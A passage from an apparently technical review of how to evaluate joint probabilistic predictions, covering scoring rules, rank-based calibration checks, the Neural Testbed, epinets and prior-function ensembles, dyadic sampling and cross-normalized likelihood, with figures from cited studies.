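All these tests involve at most 15 outcomes. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, used 16 to 4,096 outcomes, with only 30 test cases. They measured each score's *power*, the probability of detecting a wrong forecast when the probability of a false alarm is 5%. They set the size of every error so that log loss would have a power of 0.80, which made the errors in correlation small. When all pairs of outcomes had the same correlation and the forecast ignored it, a correlation of 0.21 was enough to reach that power with 16 outcomes, and 0.0012 was enough with 4,096.

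The table gives the power of each score with the best number of scenarios, averaged over the different numbers of outcomes:

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every outcome | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Ignores an equal correlation between all outcomes | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Predicts an equal correlation that doesn't exist | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
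| Ignores correlations within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

No sample-based score came close to log loss at detecting the errors in correlation. The Dawid–Sebastiani score did best, but the simulated outcomes were normal, which gave it an advantage. Marcotte and colleagues estimate that the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match log loss when a forecast ignores correlations. This is compatible with Ziel and Berk's results. The energy score can detect a large error in the correlation of two outcomes, but it is poor at detecting many tiny errors that become noticeable only when they add up in the joint log loss.

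Larger errors can be easy to detect even with many outcomes. Marcotte and colleagues also fitted a model to data from solar power plants, with 9,864 outcomes per forecast, and treated this model as the truth. They used 30 test cases and 100 scenarios per forecast. Removing all correlations lowered a hypothetical plant operator's profit by 2.3%. The energy and variogram scores always detected this error, while the CRPS did no better than chance. Adding a constant to every outcome lowered profit by 5.1%. The CRPS always detected this error, but the energy score had a power of only 0.19 and the variogram score 0.05. The energy and variogram scores were worst at detecting the most costly error, so it is better to combine one of them with the CRPS.

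No one appears to have repeated this comparison of power in 2025 or 2026, but newer work gives some idea of how the scores behave in practice. Lakatos rearranged calibrated weather scenarios to improve their dependence. In tests on a single weather variable, this gave statistically significant improvements over the strongest alternatives, of 1.1% to 2.0% in the energy score and 5.5% to 8.0% in the variogram score. The scores can also rank models differently from log loss. When Yi and Seo loosened a limit on the covariances in their weather model in 2026, the joint log loss improved for all six forecast horizons, but the energy score got worse for five of them.

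### From one-dimensional ranks to the Rosenblatt transform

A score compares forecasts but doesn't show what is wrong with them, which a calibration check can help to find. For one outcome, the usual check is the probability integral transform, or PIT. When the forecast is given as M scenarios, one can instead find the rank of the real outcome among them. If the forecast is calibrated, the M + 1 possible ranks are equally common in the long run.

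The shape of the rank histogram helps identify the problem. If the scenarios are too close together, the outcome often falls near or beyond their edges, and the histogram is U-shaped. For example, if a normal forecast has half the correct standard deviation, 41% of outcomes fall outside its central 90%. If the scenarios are too spread out, the histogram has a hump in the middle, and if they are too high or too low, it slopes. A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Marcotte and colleagues cite an example by Hamill (2001) in which every forecast is biased and the histogram is still flat.

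The *Rosenblatt transform* extends the PIT to several outcomes in the same way that the chain rule extends log loss. It applies the PIT to the first outcome, then to the second given the first, and so on:

u₁ = F(y₁), u₂ = F(y₂ | y₁), …, u_d = F(y_d | y₁, …, y_d₋₁)

If the forecast is right, these values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of one another. Both properties need checking. If the forecast treats two outcomes with a correlation of 0.8 as independent, u₁ and u₂ are each uniform, but the correlation between them is 0.79. If the outcomes are independent and the forecast gives them a correlation of 0.8, the error is visible in u₂ alone, which falls below 0.05 or above 0.95 in 44% of cases instead of 10%.

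A completely correct forecast passes whatever the order of the outcomes, but the diagnosis of a wrong one can depend on that order. Suppose today's temperature has variance 1, and tomorrow's is today's plus random noise with variance 1. A forecaster understands this relationship but predicts today's temperature one degree too low. If today comes first, u₁ shows a bias of one standard deviation and u₂ is uniform, which correctly locates the mistake. If tomorrow comes first, both values show a bias of 0.71 standard deviations, and it looks as though the forecaster made two mistakes.

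The transform also needs conditional distributions. A sequence model provides these directly, at least in the order it predicts the outcomes. But if the forecast is a set of 50 scenarios, hardly any will match the observed values of the first few outcomes, which leaves almost no data for estimating the distribution of the next one.

### Pre-rank functions

Scenarios are easier to check if each one is first reduced to a single number. A *pre-rank function* does this, for example by averaging all the temperatures in a scenario. Applying the same function to the real outcome gives a number that can be ranked among those of the scenarios. If the forecast is right, this rank is uniformly distributed, just as for a single outcome.

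The choice of function determines which errors the check can find. For the forecast that ignores a correlation of 0.8, the average of the two outcomes falls outside the central 90% of the forecast in 22% of cases instead of 10%. The absolute difference between the outcomes shows the error even more clearly, falling below the forecast median in 87% of cases instead of 50%. Either outcome on its own gives a flat histogram, which does not reveal the error.

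Laajil and colleagues used a pre-rank function for dependence to expose the error in their model that looks calibrated on each outcome separately. It divides the squared gaps between neighbouring outcomes by the overall variance. They also compared several pre-rank functions on simulated forecasts of ten normal outcomes, using 10,000 test cases with 20 scenarios per case. The forecasts had too high a mean, overly large variances, correlations that faded too quickly, or a distorted covariance matrix that left the variance of the average unchanged.

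| Pre-rank function | What it calculates | Errors it mostly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | One of the outcomes | Errors in correlation or the covariance pattern |
| Location | Average of the outcomes | The distorted covariance matrix |
| Scale | Variance across the outcomes | The wrong mean |
| Dependency | Gaps between neighbours relative to the variance | The wrong mean and the wrong variances |
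| Density | The forecast's density at the outcome | Errors in correlation or the covariance pattern |
| Principal components | Position along the forecast's main directions of variation | None of the errors tested |

The last function, which Laajil and colleagues proposed themselves, has weaknesses despite its success here. A forecast of two independent outcomes with equal variances has no main direction, so the direction the function finds in the sampled scenarios is more or less random. If the true correlation is 0.8, the real outcomes vary more than forecast along some directions and less along others, and these errors largely cancel. The outcome falls outside the central 90% of the forecast in about 10% of cases, as it should, and in the middle half in 56% of cases instead of 50%. The function therefore gives only a weak sign of an error that the simple difference reveals clearly. It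 is also safer to find the directions from a separate set of scenarios, because any set tends to be unusually spread out along its own main direction.

Laajil and colleagues also used these functions in training. They added a penalty for uneven ranks to the log loss and tested it on 18 real data sets with 2 to 16 outcomes. They measured calibration error as the average gap between the observed and ideal cumulative frequencies of the PIT values. On the *births1* data set, the penalty for dependence reduced this error from 0.112 to 0.027. On another, *scpf*, the error rose from 0.073 to 0.081. Most errors fell, but they measured each one with the same pre-rank function they had used to train the model, so the results don't show whether reducing one kind of error reduces the others.

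They report that neither log loss nor the energy score systematically worsened. The energy score result is weak evidence, because they chose the penalty's strength with a rule that allowed the score to rise by up to 10%. Pinson and Tastu's result implies that a model of two normal outcomes could leave out a perfect correlation between them and still stay within that limit.

### Simulation-based calibration

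Ranks can also test programs that compute Bayesian beliefs, which many models use to make joint predictions. In *simulation-based calibration*, one draws parameters from the prior, simulates data with them, and runs the program on the data. One then finds the rank of the true parameters among the program's samples. Over many repetitions, the ranks should be uniform.

Checking the parameters one at a time can miss wrong dependence. Suppose two parameters have independent standard normal priors and the data determine their sum almost exactly. If the sum is 2, each parameter's posterior should have mean 1 and variance ½, and the two should be almost perfectly negatively correlated, because one must be low if the other is high. A program that gets both marginals right but samples the parameters independently passes both checks, even though its samples usually have the wrong sum.

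Modrák and colleagues (2023) recommend also ranking the joint likelihood, the probability (or density) of the whole data set given the parameters. In this example, the likelihood is nearly always much higher for the true parameters than for the program's samples, so the ranks are far from uniform.

The joint likelihood also detects a program that ignores the data and returns samples from the prior. The true parameters come from the prior too, so their ranks are uniform and the program passes a check of those ranks alone. But suppose a coin's bias is drawn from a uniform prior and the coin is flipped once. In two thirds of cases, the true bias gives the observed flip a higher probability than a random draw from the prior does, whereas a correct program's samples would give half. If ten flips all land heads, the proportion is 11 in 12.

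### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A joint forecast can pass all these checks and still be of little use, like the model that outputs "cat, 70%" for every picture. Suppose two temperatures are each the sum of a shared signal with variance 0.8 and separate noise with variance 0.2. Each then has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A forecaster who knows only these long-run statistics issues the same joint forecast every day. It passes the Rosenblatt check and the check based on any pre-rank function, because it is the correct distribution for someone who knows nothing about the particular day.

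Another forecaster sees the signal each morning and predicts two independent temperatures around it, each with variance 0.2. This forecast passes the same checks, and independence is correct here because, once the signal is known, only the separate noise in each temperature is unknown. Its expected log loss is 1.10 nats lower than the first forecaster's, and its expected energy score is 0.40 instead of 0.84.

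## Simulated experiments in which the true process is known

Someone who writes a simulation knows the true process and can generate unlimited test cases from it, including several outcomes for the same input. This makes joint predictions much easier to evaluate than with real data. But they also choose the true process, and that choice can favour some methods over others.

### The Neural Testbed

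Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed in 2021. Each true process in it is a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units and random weights. The network takes a random point in the plane and gives probabilities for two labels. A *temperature* setting controls how noisy the labels are. At the lowest of the three temperatures, 0.01, nearly every point has a practically certain label, while at the highest, 0.5, many labels are hard to predict even for someone who knows the network.

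Each model trains on 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 labelled points. It then predicts labels at new random points, one at a time and in batches of ten. The final scores are averages over all the noise levels and training-set sizes.

Osband and colleagues compared seven methods. Three are a single network, a plain ensemble and dropout. *Bayes by Backprop* learns a normal distribution for every weight and draws each hypothesis from these distributions. A *hypermodel* learns a function that turns a few random numbers into a full set of weights. *Stochastic-gradient MCMC* adds noise to the weights throughout a very long training run, so that they move among settings that fit the data, and saves regular snapshots as hypotheses. The last method is an ensemble with *prior functions*, which are fixed random networks added to its members.

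| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Order-1 loss | Ten times order-1 loss | Order-10 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.375 |
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.28 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.30 | 1.107 |
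| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.29 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 1.22 | 0.947 |

The losses are KL divergences from the true process, in nats. The methods have nearly the same marginal scores. The ensemble with prior functions ranks last on both accuracy and calibration error, but it has the second-best order-10 loss.

A single network treats outcomes as independent, so its expected order-10 loss is exactly ten times its order-1 loss. The table lists an order-10 loss of 1.367 instead of 1.29, and rounding explains at most 0.005 of the gap. Bias from averaging sampled hypotheses can't explain it either, because a single network has none. The published procedure draws new processes and training data for each run at a given order. The two columns therefore probably come from different sets of problems, and the order-10 problems happened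 to be harder. If so, the gap of about 0.08 gives a rough idea of the table's precision.

The first four methods in the table all have order-10 losses 5% to 7% above ten times their order-1 losses. This suggests that each column used the same problems for every method, which would make comparisons within a column more precise than that 5% to 7% gap implies. Even so, the differences among those four methods are too small to mean much.

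The other three methods are clearly better at order 10. Multiplying the order-1 loss by ten and adding 6% for the harder problems gives the loss expected without any dependence, which is 1.37 for the ensemble with prior functions and 1.29 for MCMC. Their actual losses are both about 0.35 lower. So MCMC seems to beat the ensemble because its marginal predictions are better, and the two gain about equally from dependence. MCMC also needs half a million training steps and orders of magnitude more computation. With unlimited computation it should approach exact Bayesian inference, but nobody knows the exact Bayesian score on these problems, so it is unclear how far a better method could reduce the loss of 0.947.

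### Prior functions

Prior functions serve the same purpose in an ensemble as the prior network does in an epinet. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and its own frozen random network, so the members keep much of their random variation on inputs far from the training data.

In a region with no training data, the members of a plain ensemble might all give "yes" a probability of about 0.5. With prior functions, half of them might give 0.9 and the other half 0.1, which leaves the marginal prediction at 0.5. Each member's random network varies smoothly, so a member that gives 0.9 at one point also gives about 0.9 at a neighbouring point. The ensemble with prior functions therefore gives two neighbouring points a 0.82 probability of having the same label, while the plain ensemble gives 0.5.

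*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses linear regression to show why the members of a plain ensemble may not differ at all. They start from different random weights, but the loss has only one minimum, so they all end up there.

The simplest case has one unknown number θ with a standard normal prior and one measurement y with noise variance 1. The exact Bayesian answer has mean y/2 and variance ½. Three kinds of ensemble give different answers:

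- **Plain ensemble:** every member minimises (θ − y)² + θ² and gets y/2, so the variance is 0.
- **With prior functions:** each member draws its own a from the prior and minimises (θ − y)² + (θ − a)². The answers are (y + a)/2, with variance ¼.
- **With prior functions and bootstrapping:** each member also adds its own random noise b to the measurement. The answers are (y + a + b)/2, with variance ½, which is exactly right.

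*Bootstrapping* here means giving each member a randomly altered version of the training data. In this example, doubling the variance of *a* would make it unnecessary. But with *n* measurements the right variance for *a* is *n* + 1, so no single value works if the data are much more informative about some parameters than others. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting error. For two parameters with signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 0.01, if an ensemble without bootstrapping has the right average, it is still at least 1.29 nats from the exact beliefs after 100 measurements, however it is tuned.

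Their simulations with neural networks and 100 input dimensions are consistent with this. Bootstrapping added nothing to prior functions when they tuned each method separately for every problem, but it helped when they used one setting for all problems. It also helped when they made the noise uneven by changing a quarter of the "1" labels in the training data to "0". In that test, the improvement was statistically significant for joint predictions but not for marginal ones.

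In the original Testbed, prior functions helped mainly with training sets of 30 points or fewer. Four of the seven sizes are that small, so the average gain in the table depends partly on which sizes Osband and colleagues chose. The gain also increased with the order τ.

A bigger reservation is that the prior functions came from exactly the same distribution as the true processes, which nobody knows when working with real data. Their size was also set using the known temperature. The hypermodel's prior was similar to the true processes too. The plain ensemble used the right kind of network but had no such prior. Its loss of 1.356, against 1.015 with prior functions, therefore reflects both the lack of variation between its members and the lack of a correct prior.

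Osband and colleagues also tuned every method on the scores they later reported, choosing the settings that minimised the order-1 loss plus a tenth of the order-10 loss. This probably did less to favour the winners, since Bayes by Backprop came last even though its grid had 1,728 combinations of settings, compared with 150 for the ensemble with prior functions.

To check that the results didn't depend on one kind of true process, the experiments used true networks with seven activation functions (the nonlinear step in each unit) and widths from 5 to 100 units, without retuning the methods. The methods' order-10 scores were highly correlated across these variants. Their order-1 scores were sometimes negatively correlated, which is unsurprising when the differences are mostly noise. But every variant was a random two-layer network with two inputs, so the results provide little evidence about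 other kinds of true process.

### Regret in simulated bandits

To test whether Testbed scores are related to the quality of decisions, Osband and colleagues built a bandit with 1,000 actions, each a random point in 50 dimensions. A random network set each action's probability of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. They ran six of the methods for 50,000 steps using Thompson sampling, but left out MCMC because it was too slow. Total regret correlated strongly with order-10 loss on the two-dimensional Testbed, but not significantly with order-1 loss. The pattern was the same in smaller bandits with 2 and 10 dimensions.

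*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* repeated the experiment in 2023 with 100 dimensions and with the epinet in place of Bayes by Backprop. The correlation with regret was 0.73 for joint loss (5th to 95th percentile: 0.65 to 0.81) and −0.01 for marginal loss (−0.23 to 0.21). The epinet had the lowest regret and used far less computation than a large ensemble.

The second correlation doesn't show that marginal predictions are unimportant for decisions, because the order-1 losses of the six methods that played the bandit ranged only from 0.128 to 0.130 in the original Testbed, and differences that small could hardly predict anything. The first correlation is real evidence, but it comes from only six methods, each run many times. Three of them use prior functions and three don't, so the correlation probably reflects the contrast between these groups more than a smooth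 relationship between joint loss and regret.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used a much smaller bandit with four actions, a linear true process and noise that varied between actions. They tuned each kind of ensemble for the lowest final regret. The plain ensemble did far worse than the other two because its members all make the same predictions, so Thompson sampling always takes the action with the highest current estimate and never explores. Adding prior functions lowered regret a lot, and adding bootstrapping lowered it further.

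The 2023 study also used a collection of hand-designed reinforcement-learning tasks. Methods with better joint predictions on the Testbed again tended to perform better, while the quality of marginal predictions had no strong relationship with performance. Only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large versions of the tasks that most require exploration. These results are the best answer so far to the worry about a correct prior, because random networks did not generate the tasks.

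### More input dimensions

Ten random points in the plane are often close enough together to be related, but ten random points in 100 dimensions seldom are. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband and colleagues studied this problem with logistic regression, where the label depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights are random and the noise is very low, so the label is almost always "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. They compared three forecasters who have seen no training data:

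- One predicts 50:50 for every label, independently.
- One has the right marginals but expects the same label at every input.
- One knows how the process draws its weights and makes the correct joint prediction.

With 100 dimensions and ten outcomes, the expected losses in nats are approximately:

| Forecaster | Ten random inputs | One input repeated | Two inputs repeated (dyadic) |
|---|---|---|---|
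| Independent 50:50 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Same label everywhere | 13.7 | 0.69 | 7.2 |
| Correct | 6.84 | 0.69 | 1.38 |

As with the bag of coins, only dyadic sampling clearly separates the correct forecaster from the other two, and this agrees with the simulations.

Osband and colleagues also tried larger batches of random inputs. They report that with five or more dimensions, the correct forecaster's loss was still more than half the 50:50 forecaster's, even with 10,000 outcomes. They conclude that the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with the dimension. An exact calculation would give a very different result. In five dimensions, a flat cut through the origin can divide 10,000 points in at most about 8 × 10¹⁴ ways. Apart from the slight noise, the correct forecaster's expected loss is therefore at most about 34 nats, while the 50:50 forecaster's is 6,931. Batches of about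 nine outcomes per dimension would be enough to show a twofold difference in loss.

The failure almost certainly comes from estimating the joint probability with sampled hypotheses. Osband and colleagues used 10,000 of them, but hardly any random set of weights would label all 10,000 points correctly. Because the noise is so low, each hypothesis also assigns very high probability to most of its wrong labels, which makes the estimated loss far too high. The practical case for dyadic sampling still holds, since it avoids the large batches that make the calculation fail, but the experiment is poor evidence about how many outcomes a joint score needs in principle.

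They then extended the Neural Testbed to 10 and 100 dimensions, with up to 1,000 training points per dimension. At 100 dimensions, the order-10 loss on random inputs gave no more information than the marginal loss. Dyadic sampling separated the methods clearly, and their ranking was similar to the original Testbed's in two dimensions. Prior functions seemed to stop helping above two dimensions when the test inputs were random, but dyadic sampling showed that they still gave large gains. As the dimension increased, prior functions also kept helping with larger training sets, presumably because the same number of points covers a high-dimensional space more thinly.

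### Transformers that predict in context

No one appears to have repeated the Neural Testbed's full comparison with newer methods in 2025 or 2026. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares 17 methods on 13 partly simulated data sets, but it measures how well their uncertainty estimates rank individual inputs. This doesn't test joint predictions, because two models could rank the inputs identically and still predict opposite dependence between the outcomes.

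Other recent simulations use transformers that predict in context, meaning that they take a set of examples and predict the outcome for a new input without retraining. The same trained network can predict each outcome from the original examples only, which treats the outcomes as independent, or it can add each outcome to the examples before predicting the next. The comparison is unusually clean because both methods use the same network and have the same marginal predictions.

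*Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* made this comparison in 2025 with 16 outcomes at a time. On functions from Gaussian processes, the average log density (higher is better) was 2.22 when outcomes were treated as independent and 2.57 when they were fed back into the model. On sawtooth functions, it rose from 0.94 to 1.05. A transformer that directly outputs a joint normal distribution scored 0.80 and −0.43, below the independent predictions on both. However, its low scores may not be due to wrong dependence, because it could use only normal distributions while the others used more flexible ones.

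The same paper includes a case where marginal scores miss a large error. It trained transformers on simulations of two theories about how people combine sight and sound, then used them to calculate how much more probable one theory made the results of real experiments, with 400 trials per data set. It checked the results against a separate, more accurate calculation. When predicting 16 outcomes from other trials, the two ways of using the network had almost the same average log density, −2.76 and −2.77. But the typical error in comparing the theories was 2.4 nats with feedback and 36.2 without it. Dependence between outcomes can have a much larger effect over 400 outcomes than over 16, especially when the calculation starts with no examples.

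Mittal and colleagues derive the expected gain from feeding outcomes back when each outcome is an unknown average plus normal noise. In one arm of their simulated bandit, the unknown average and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5. In the other, the standard deviation is 0.9 for the average and 0.1 for the noise, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. Before any data arrive, the expected gain on ten rewards is 2.3 nats for the first arm and 18.7 for the second.

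Another experiment tested the two approaches on choosing which inputs to label. Some groups of inputs had noisy outcomes, so one-step predictions there stayed uncertain however many labels the model had seen. The other approach simulated 20 outcomes at an input and averaged them, repeated this 20 times, and measured how much the averages varied. Averaging removes most of the noise and leaves the uncertainty that labels could reduce. With this method, the model needed nearly ten times fewer labels to reach the same log loss. The experiment used uneven noise to make this distinction matter, so the reduction would probably be smaller on many other problems.

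Feeding outcomes back into a model works only if its predictions are consistent over time. Its current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it could make after seeing the next outcome. Mittal and colleagues give an example that violates this *martingale* condition. After a first outcome of 1, a model gives the next outcome a 1/3 probability of being 0. If it first generates that next outcome itself, its average probability of a 0 afterwards is 5/6, although it has received no new data. Many transformers are designed to ignore the order of their examples, but Mittal and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee consistency. In their simulations, ordinary transformers that read examples in sequence did about 10% better than the order-ignoring ones on sequences longer than those in training.

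*PFN-TS* (2026), which uses in-context transformers for Thompson sampling, notes that TabPFN and TabICL, two prominent models for tabular data, don't satisfy the martingale condition exactly either. It cites experiments in which TabPFN's simulated predictions still converged to a limit. But even when the condition holds exactly, that limit need not equal the true average outcome.

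## Tests on real data with one recorded outcome per input

Most real data sets record only one outcome for each input, but a tester can still compute joint log loss on a batch of recorded outcomes. In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) tried this and rejected it for two reasons. When they compared methods on random batches of five inputs, the marginal scores almost entirely determined the joint scores. The inputs in a random batch also tend to lie far apart, so their outcomes are nearly uncorrelated.

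The evidence about the marginal scores is a scatter plot with one point per method. The marginal and joint scores rise together, but the paper doesn't report how closely. Some agreement is inevitable, because a model's joint loss is the sum of its marginal losses minus whatever it gains from modeling dependence.

Still, comparing the sizes of the losses makes the claim easy to believe. Suppose every pair among five normal outcomes has a correlation of 0.1. A model that ignores the correlation loses 0.04 nats on the batch, while one that overstates every standard deviation by 20% loses 0.15. If the correlation were 0.8, the model that ignores it would lose 2.5 nats, and the error in the standard deviations would hardly matter.

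### Cross-normalized likelihood

Wang and colleagues therefore changed both the score and the batches. Their method is for regression, where a model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome and a matrix C of correlations between outcomes. They replace every model's means and standard deviations with those of one reference model and let each model keep its own C. The *cross-normalized log-likelihood* of a batch of outcomes y is

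XLL = ln N(y | μ_ref, D C D)

Here N is the normal density, μ_ref is the vector of reference means, and D is the diagonal matrix of reference standard deviations. Because all the models now have the same marginals, their scores can differ only through their correlations.

Suppose two outcomes are both one standard deviation above their reference means. A model with a correlation of 0.8 has a log loss of 1.88 nats, and a model with no correlation has a log loss of 2.84. If one outcome is instead one standard deviation below its mean, the first model's loss rises to 6.33 and the second's stays at 2.84.

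For each test input, Wang and colleagues form a batch of the five points most strongly correlated with it according to a reference model. They use each model in turn as the reference and average the results. The ranking of the methods was fairly consistent across reference models.

That consistency is more reassuring than their theorem about imperfect references. The theorem bounds the resulting error at order b^(3/2) √ξ / λ, where b is the batch size, ξ is the KL divergence between the true and the reference marginals, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. For b = 5 and ξ = 0.01, the bound is 1.1/λ nats times an unspecified constant, which could easily exceed the differences between methods.

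Combining one model's correlations with another's marginals can also mislead, because the right correlations depend on what a model knows. In the example of two temperatures that share a signal, a forecaster who sees the signal is right to predict no correlation, and one who doesn't is right to predict 0.8. The better informed forecaster scores 0.51 nats worse when the less informed one is the reference, and the less informed one scores 1.27 nats worse when the roles are reversed. Averaging over both references ranks the two correctly here, but using only one could rank them wrongly. This should matter less when all the models learn from the same data, as they did in these experiments.

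### How well the score tracks useful correlations

To check the score, Wang and colleagues drew random functions from a Gaussian process, which let them calculate the correct correlations. They defined a model's *metacorrelation* as the correlation between its correlations and the correct ones. This measures whether the pattern of correlations is right but not whether their strength is, so a model whose correlations were all half what they should be would still have a metacorrelation of 1.

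They also tested the models on *transductive active learning*, in which a model chooses which inputs to label and knows in advance which test inputs matter. Labelling an input helps when its outcome is strongly correlated with the outcomes at those test inputs. The same model always made the final predictions, so only the choice of inputs varied. Across methods and settings, metacorrelation had a correlation of 0.762 with the final model's log-likelihood after one round of labelling. When the models chose inputs by marginal uncertainty alone, the results seemed unrelated to how accurate their variances were.

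The 0.762 figure is for metacorrelation, not the cross-normalized score. Wang and colleagues show in plots that the score rises with both metacorrelation and active-learning performance, but they don't give coefficients for these relationships.

They then compared seven methods on eight standard regression data sets, training on 20% of each. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples network weights from an approximation to the exact Bayesian beliefs and takes a great deal of computation. The functional Bayesian network learns with a Gaussian-process prior over functions, and noisy natural gradient learns a normal distribution over the weights that allows for correlations between them. The table gives mean ranks, from 0 for the best method to 6 for the worst:

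| Method | Cross-normalized likelihood | Active learning, by log-likelihood | Active learning, by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.82 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 1.91 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Functional Bayesian network | 2.28 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Noisy natural gradient | 3.88 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.36 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
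| Dropout | 4.73 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Dropout had good marginal log-likelihoods but the worst correlations overall, which marginal scores would not have shown. It still came second on one data set, *Naval*.

Ranks can make small differences look large. On *Kin8nm*, the Gaussian process had an average rank of 1.24 and Bayes by Backprop 4.37, but their scores were 0.902 and 0.892. Only dropout, at 0.796, was clearly different from the rest.

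Across the seven methods, the cross-normalized ranks agree fairly well with the active-learning ranks, with a correlation of about 0.85 for log-likelihood and 0.70 for squared error. The ensemble and dropout account for most of the disagreement. By squared error, dropout chose slightly more useful inputs than the ensemble did, although the two methods have very different cross-normalized ranks.

### Ten classification data sets

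Wen and colleagues defend joint log loss because it guarantees good decisions and because it works for classification as well as regression. The second point is an advantage over cross-normalization, which needs means, standard deviations and correlations. But the guarantee doesn't resolve the objection about random batches. A low loss on unrelated inputs guarantees good decisions only about unrelated inputs. It is little evidence of good decisions about, for example, which two similar films to recommend.

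In 2022, Osband and colleagues used dyadic sampling instead of random batches, which they accepted are uninformative when inputs have many dimensions. They tested the seven methods from the Neural Testbed on ten data sets. Seven of the data sets contain images, mostly of handwritten characters, and the other three are tables about irises, wine quality and credit risk. They trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or all of the available examples, and tuned each method separately for every data set and training size.

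No method had a significantly better marginal loss than a single network, but the dyadic losses of order 10 differed widely. A method's dyadic loss on simulated data correlated strongly with its loss on real data (0.94, interval 0.86 to 0.99). The results were much the same when Osband and colleagues used only the full training sets. The correlation was significant on every data set except the iris data set.

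These results separate the effect of dependence from that of the marginals without any normalization. Taken alone, each of the ten inputs in a dyadic batch is a random test input, so a model that treats outcomes as independent has an expected dyadic loss of exactly ten times its marginal loss. When methods have similar marginal losses, large gaps between their dyadic losses must therefore come from the dependence in their predictions.

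The correlation of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only seven methods and both scores come from dyadic sampling. It suggests that the simulated problems are a good substitute for real ones when computing this particular score. The study didn't test whether the score predicts good decisions on the real data.

### What a repeated label can and can't test

In the simulations, each copy of an input gets a freshly drawn label, but on real data all the copies share the one recorded label. Osband and colleagues treat the recorded label as certain, arguing that their basic network could not have been so accurate if the labels were very random. Treating labels as certain is reasonable for handwritten digits but less so for credit risk, where two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes.

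Copying labels has an odd effect on the score. Suppose a model gives the recorded label an average probability of 0.7, and the batch has five copies of the input. The joint loss depends on how much the model's hypotheses disagree:

| Probability of the recorded label under each hypothesis | Joint loss on five copies (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 under all of them | 1.78 |
| 0.9 under half, 0.5 under half | 1.17 |
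| 1 under half, 0.4 under half | 0.68 |
| 1 under 70%, 0 under 30% | 0.36 |

For five copies of a single input, if the average probability of the right label is fixed, more disagreement between hypotheses never raises the loss, because the average of the fifth powers is never less than the fifth power of the average. With two inputs, disagreement can raise the loss only by linking them wrongly. Say one hypothesis gives the right label a probability of 1 on the first input and 0.4 on the second, and the other hypothesis does the reverse. With five copies of each input, the loss is 4.58 nats, compared with 3.57 for a model that treats all ten outcomes as independent.

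Dyadic sampling with copied labels can therefore detect hypotheses that disagree too little, or that link unrelated inputs, but not hypotheses that disagree too much. For the drawing that might be a rabbit or a duck, a network that predicts people will split evenly has a loss of 3.47 nats on five copies. A network that predicts everyone will choose the same label, with either label equally likely, has a loss of only 0.69 nats. If people do split evenly, the test gives the better score to the wrong network.

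This is a reason for caution about methods with prior functions, which work by adding disagreement. But these methods also did well in simulations with freshly drawn labels, including fairly noisy ones, so copied labels can't fully explain their success.

By 2023, Osband and colleagues had extended the test to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and combined them into ensembles of up to 100. They also attached epinets to single classifiers of several sizes. The epinet barely changed the marginal predictions but gave a much lower joint loss than the ensemble of 100, with fewer parameters than two ordinary networks. It also beat four other methods that they had tuned to reduce joint loss without raising marginal loss. Results were similar on two smaller photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All these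 tests copy a single recorded label, so they can't rule out that the epinet's hypotheses disagree too much.

### Updating on five new digits

In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues updated dropout networks on five new handwritten digits by reweighting the dropout masks instead of retraining. By the chain rule, the reweighted prediction for a sixth digit follows from the model's joint prediction for all six labels. The test therefore checks dependence between different inputs using one real label for each, with no copied labels.

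They began with 20 labelled digits and repeated the test as the training set grew. Each update used 10,000 masks. The informative digits came from a sequence chosen so well that training on the first 70 gave 90% accuracy. The average changes, compared with ignoring the five new labels, were:

| New labels | Method | Change in log loss (nats) | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
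| Informative | Reweight the masks | +0.16 | −5.7 |
| Informative | Retrain | −0.062 | +2.0 |
| Random | Reweight the masks | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Random | Retrain | −0.075 | +1.8 |

The results for random digits also bear on the claim that random batches are nearly uncorrelated. Retraining on five random digits lowered the loss on other digits by 0.075 nats, so the labels carry some information about one another, at least when training data are scarce. If the gain grows in proportion to the number of new labels, the total correlation of six random digits is roughly 0.2 nats. That is probably small compared with the six marginal losses, as Wang and colleagues would expect, but dropout's joint predictions captured none of it.

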